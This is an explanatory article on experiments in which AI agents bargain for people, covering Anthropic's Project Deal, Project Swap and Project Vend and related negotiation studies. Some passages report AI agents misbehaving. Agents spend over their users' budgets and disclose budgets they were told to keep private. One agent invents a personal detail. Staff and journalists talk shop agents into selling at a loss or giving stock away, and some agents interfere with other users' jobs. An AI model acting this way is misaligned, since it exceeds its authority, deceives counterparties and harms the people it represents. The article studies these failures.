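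The agents traded on Slack, a workplace messaging service. Software picked agents at random, and the chosen agent could list an item, make an offer or close a deal. The agents wrote ordinary messages, with no set protocol, and couldn't consult the people they represented. They listed more than 500 items and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The employees then met and handed over the goods, which included a snowboard and a bag of 19 ping-pong balls.

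That was one of four markets that Anthropic ran in parallel with the same people and belongings. In the real market and one other, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's leading model. In the remaining two, each person had a 50% chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Participants filled in a survey before learning which market was real or how the markets differed.

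### What a stronger model is worth

The table compares the results of people represented by Opus with those of people represented by Haiku. The last column gives the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the model had no effect.

| Measure | Difference with Opus 4.5 | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Price of the same item, as seller | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price of the same item, as buyer | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
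| Deals per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |

The average price was $20.05, so a few dollars mattered. In one case, a Haiku agent sold a broken folding bike for $38, while an Opus agent sold it to the same buyer for $65. Opus's advantage may come partly from asking for more. It listed a lab-grown ruby at $60 and several bidders pushed the price up to $65, while Haiku listed the ruby at $40 and settled for $35. In the bilateral-trade tournament, o3 also opened with high prices and got the best results as a seller.

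The price estimates may be somewhat too high because the agents chose their own deals. Anthropic acknowledges that Opus may have been better at finding good opportunities as well as at haggling. The extra deals may also have come partly at the expense of people with Haiku. The real market, where everyone had Opus, produced 186 deals, slightly fewer than the average of about 196 across all four markets, so these results don't suggest that giving everyone the stronger model would increase trade.

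In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) found a similar advantage in consumer bargaining. The researchers, from Stanford, the University of Toronto and elsewhere, used real products and retail prices but simulated the transactions. A buyer agent had a budget and tried to get a discount on a car, a house or an electronic device. The seller agent also knew the wholesale cost, which GPT-4o had estimated.

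The researchers compared pairs of agents on 39 negotiations that every pair had completed. They treated DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from January 2025, as the strong agent.

| Buyer | Seller | Average discount from retail price | Change in average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.1% | – |
| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0% | +2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.1% | +2% |
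| Qwen2.5 14B | DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | +1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 17.4% | −14% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5 7B | 13.1% | −8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5 14B | 11.3% | −7% |

Paying 2% more may sound minor, but buyers with GPT-3.5 got only about half the discount that buyers with DeepSeek-R1 got.

The sellers lose a larger share of their profit than the 14% figure suggests. The paper calls the 14% lost earnings, and *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025), an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, calls it lost profit. However, the figure compares prices, and most of a price covers costs. For example, one of the products is a Toyota Camry with a retail price of $26,995 and an estimated cost of $21,596. The seller makes about $3,750 at a 6.1% discount but only about $700 at a 17.4% discount, so a 12% drop in price removes about 80% of the profit.

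In the simulation, the seller's model affected the discount much more than the buyer's did. Changing the buyer's model moved the average discount by at most 2.6 percentage points against a GPT-3.5 seller, while changing the seller's model moved it by up to 14.9 points against a GPT-3.5 buyer. In Project Deal, a stronger model helped buyers and sellers about equally. Which side gains more from a better agent therefore seems to depend on the market.

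Project Deal gives some support for using games to test agents. Stronger models usually did better in games with payoff tables, and in Project Deal, which had no such tables, Opus also did better than the weaker Haiku. But the two models were far apart in ability, so the result doesn't show that a game can correctly rank two models that are close.

### Did people notice that they had the weaker agent?

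The survey asked people how fair each deal was, from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). The average was 4.05 for deals made by Opus and 4.06 for deals made by Haiku. People represented by Opus were slightly more satisfied with their deals, by 0.22 points on a seven-point scale, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Anthropic concludes that people with worse agents might not realise they are losing out.

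Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, attributes this to people seeing the deal they got but not the one they might have got. That would be true in most real markets, but it can't fully explain the survey, because participants saw and ranked their results from all four markets. Among the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results.

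A group of 28 is too small to settle the question. At least 20 would have had to prefer Opus for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The average fairness rating could also hide complaints. If half the people thought the deals were unfair to the buyers and half thought they were unfair to the sellers, the average would still be 4.

People may also have cared about more than money, so prices alone don't show who got the better deal. Someone clearing out a closet, for example, might prefer the market in which more of their things sold, even at lower prices.

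### Does it help to ask for a hard bargainer?

Some participants asked their agents to be friendly, since they would be trading with colleagues. Others asked for tough haggling and low opening offers. Anthropic found that aggressive instructions did not significantly affect whether items sold or what buyers paid. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but mainly because they had named higher asking prices in their interviews.

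The agents could follow instructions about style. One participant wanted his agent to talk like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, and it stayed in character while haggling over a bike and selling a toy dog.

This is weak evidence that instructions don't matter. People chose their own instructions, so those who asked for aggression may have differed in other ways, such as what they owned. The estimates are also imprecise. Aggressive buyers paid an estimated $0.56 more, but the published p-value implies a margin of error of nearly $4 in either direction, so aggression might have saved buyers as much as having Opus did.

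Project Swap, a book-trading experiment published in September 2026, provides better evidence. Anthropic re-ran its markets dozens of times with different models and instructions, so the comparison didn't depend on what people happened to ask for. The choice of model again affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did.

The MIT competition seems to suggest the opposite, because agents with warmer prompts reached more deals. But all its agents used the same model, so it couldn't compare the effect of prompts with the effect of models. It was also large enough to detect very small effects that a study of 69 people could easily miss.

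Instructions may matter more in other settings. Anthropic notes that its result is in tension with work by Imas, Lee and Misra (2025), who found that people's prompting strategies affected how well their agents did. Baronchelli cites a study of pricing agents by Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, in which small changes to harmless-looking instructions affected how far prices rose above competitive levels. A person who switches to a better model may still lose money by wording a request badly.

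### Finding out what the person wants

In Project Swap, employees in six offices each brought a book to give away. Claude spent about five minutes asking each person what they liked to read, and an agent then tried to trade for a book they would enjoy. Participants also ranked ten books, which let the researchers check how well the agent understood their taste.

The agent's ranking matched the person's on 61% of pairs. Ten books make 45 pairs, so the agent got about 27 right, compared with the 22 or 23 expected from guessing. Anthropic reasonably calls this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, but the agent could still make many bad trades.

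Even an agent that bargains perfectly can get its person the wrong book if it misjudges what they like. Suppose two agents swap books because each thinks its person will prefer the other's book. If each is right 61% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, both people gain in only 37% of swaps (0.61 × 0.61), and both end up with a book they like less in 15%. The real losses were probably smaller than this suggests, because an agent is more likely to confuse two books that its person likes about equally.

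Anthropic found that the agents traded well, and that the markets fell short mostly because the agents lacked information about the people they represented. A game with payoff tables would hide this kind of loss.

In a similar mishap in Project Deal, one agent bought its user a snowboard identical to one he already owned. Anthropic saw this as partly a success, since the agent had guessed his taste so accurately from a short interview. But the agent hadn't learned what he needed. A payoff table that gave points for snowboards would have scored the purchase as a good deal.

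Many other tests don't require the agent to find out what someone wants. In one setting from *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026), an agent plays a job seeker trying to match with a company. Its instructions include everyone else's preferences and a "True Preference List" that ranks all five companies. *Paying to Know* (2026) notes that most long-running shopping benchmarks also assume that preferences are given rather than discovered.

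Asking more questions would help, but people have limited patience. According to *Paying to Know*, an agent that asks twenty questions before every purchase would be worse than an ordinary online shop. The paper proposes that agents separate lasting preferences, such as a usual budget or favourite brand, from what the person wants this time, so they don't have to ask about everything before each purchase. It also cites a 2026 model by Cao and Hu in which several rounds of questions reduced mismatches far more than a longer list of final suggestions.

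Selling in Project Deal was closer to the games than buying was. Sellers had named asking and minimum prices in their interviews, so their agents had something like a walk-away value. A person selling a bike can usually name a price, but would find it harder to explain in five minutes which of ten unfamiliar books they would enjoy.

### When an agent spends too much

Even when a person gives a clear limit, the agent may not keep to it. Stanford HAI gives the example of a buyer who wanted to spend $500 on a phone that usually costs $1,000. The agent agreed to pay $900, which was below the usual price but $400 over budget.

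Zhu, Sun and colleagues tested nine models with budgets that ranged from 120% of the retail price down to 80% of the wholesale cost. At the lowest budget, no deal was possible unless one side broke its limit, so the agents should have walked away. Qwen2.5 7B went over budget in 11.8% of negotiations and GPT-3.5 in 6.3%. The stronger models did so less often, but OpenAI's o3, the best bargainer overall, still went over budget in 2.7% of negotiations, compared with 0.4% for GPT-4o mini.

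Those rates understate the risk for people with little money. No model went over budget when the budget was at or above the retail price, so all the violations came from the three lower budgets. If each budget made up a fifth of the negotiations, o3's rate at those lower budgets was about 4.6%. The counts also depend on how accurately GPT-4o judged from the conversations whether the buyer had accepted.

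Large budgets led some buyers to a different mistake, paying more than the retail price. Sellers often asked early on what buyers could spend, and many buyers told them, despite instructions to keep the budget private unless necessary. Sellers then moved their prices towards that figure.

Buyers with large budgets also got smaller discounts. The researchers interpret this as a lack of effort, but part of the gap comes from the setup. A buyer with a budget below the retail price can't afford the product without a discount, while a richer buyer can stop haggling at any time.

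A shopping agent can reveal how much its user would pay without mentioning a number. *When Agents Shop for You* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents shop for wireless headphones. Some agents get a secret budget, and others get only a description of the person, such as a music enthusiast with a comfortable career. Another model then reads the conversation and estimates how much the person would pay. The description is a more realistic test of discretion than a hidden number, because people often describe themselves to an agent without thinking of those details as bargaining secrets.

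An agent can also say things its user never authorised. In Project Deal, an agent arranging for its user to spend a day with a colleague's dog apologised for a late reply, saying it had been busy moving into a new place. Anthropic suspects that Claude was playing the part of a person chatting online. The invented detail did no harm, and the dog date went ahead. A similar invention could cause trouble in a negotiation where the other side relies on what the agent says.

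### Less friendly customers

Project Deal's participants were volunteers who worked for Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, and they were spending money it had given them. They would also still see each other afterwards. Anthropic acknowledges that the market wasn't especially competitive or adversarial, and warns that agents in business might face attempts to extract secrets from them or give them hidden instructions.

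Anthropic's employees were much harder on an agent in another experiment, *Project Vend*, in which a modified Claude called Claudius ran a small shop in the office. The first version used Claude Sonnet 3.7, a model from early 2025. According to Anthropic, mischievous staff goaded it into selling products, particularly tungsten cubes, at a substantial loss. It also missed easy profits. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind.

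PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) describes a similar failure at *The Wall Street Journal*, where journalists talked a shop agent into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and the rest of its stock.

These shops dealt with people who were trying to trick them, so they can't be compared directly with Project Deal, but they suggest that a good result among cooperative agents may not last once someone starts looking for weaknesses. Like Project Deal, most of the negotiation games don't test for this, because the opponent is usually another language model told to bargain rather than a person trying to exploit the agent.

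All the agents in Project Deal and Project Swap were also versions of Claude. Agents from other companies may behave differently. In the simulations by Paliskara and colleagues, for example, GPT and Qwen agents interfered with other users' jobs, but Claude Opus 5 didn't. A market with agents from several companies might need rules that an all-Claude market wouldn't need.

Everyone in Project Deal had an agent, so it couldn't show how people without one would do in the same market. Baronchelli points to research by Laurito and colleagues, which found that language models choosing between comparable products tended to favour descriptions written by other language models. People who write their own listings might do worse in a market full of agents, even if they bargain well.

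Companies such as Walmart already use agents to negotiate with suppliers, where the stakes are higher, but this doesn't show that the agents get good terms. Stanford HAI warns that suppliers with few resources could lose millions as large companies automate these negotiations, though it bases this warning on the simulated purchases rather than observed losses. A company could test its own agent by randomly assigning similar contracts to the agent or to an employee, then comparing prices, late deliveries and how many suppliers agreed to renew. Comparing only prices might make an agent look successful even if it had pushed a supplier so hard that the supplier left.
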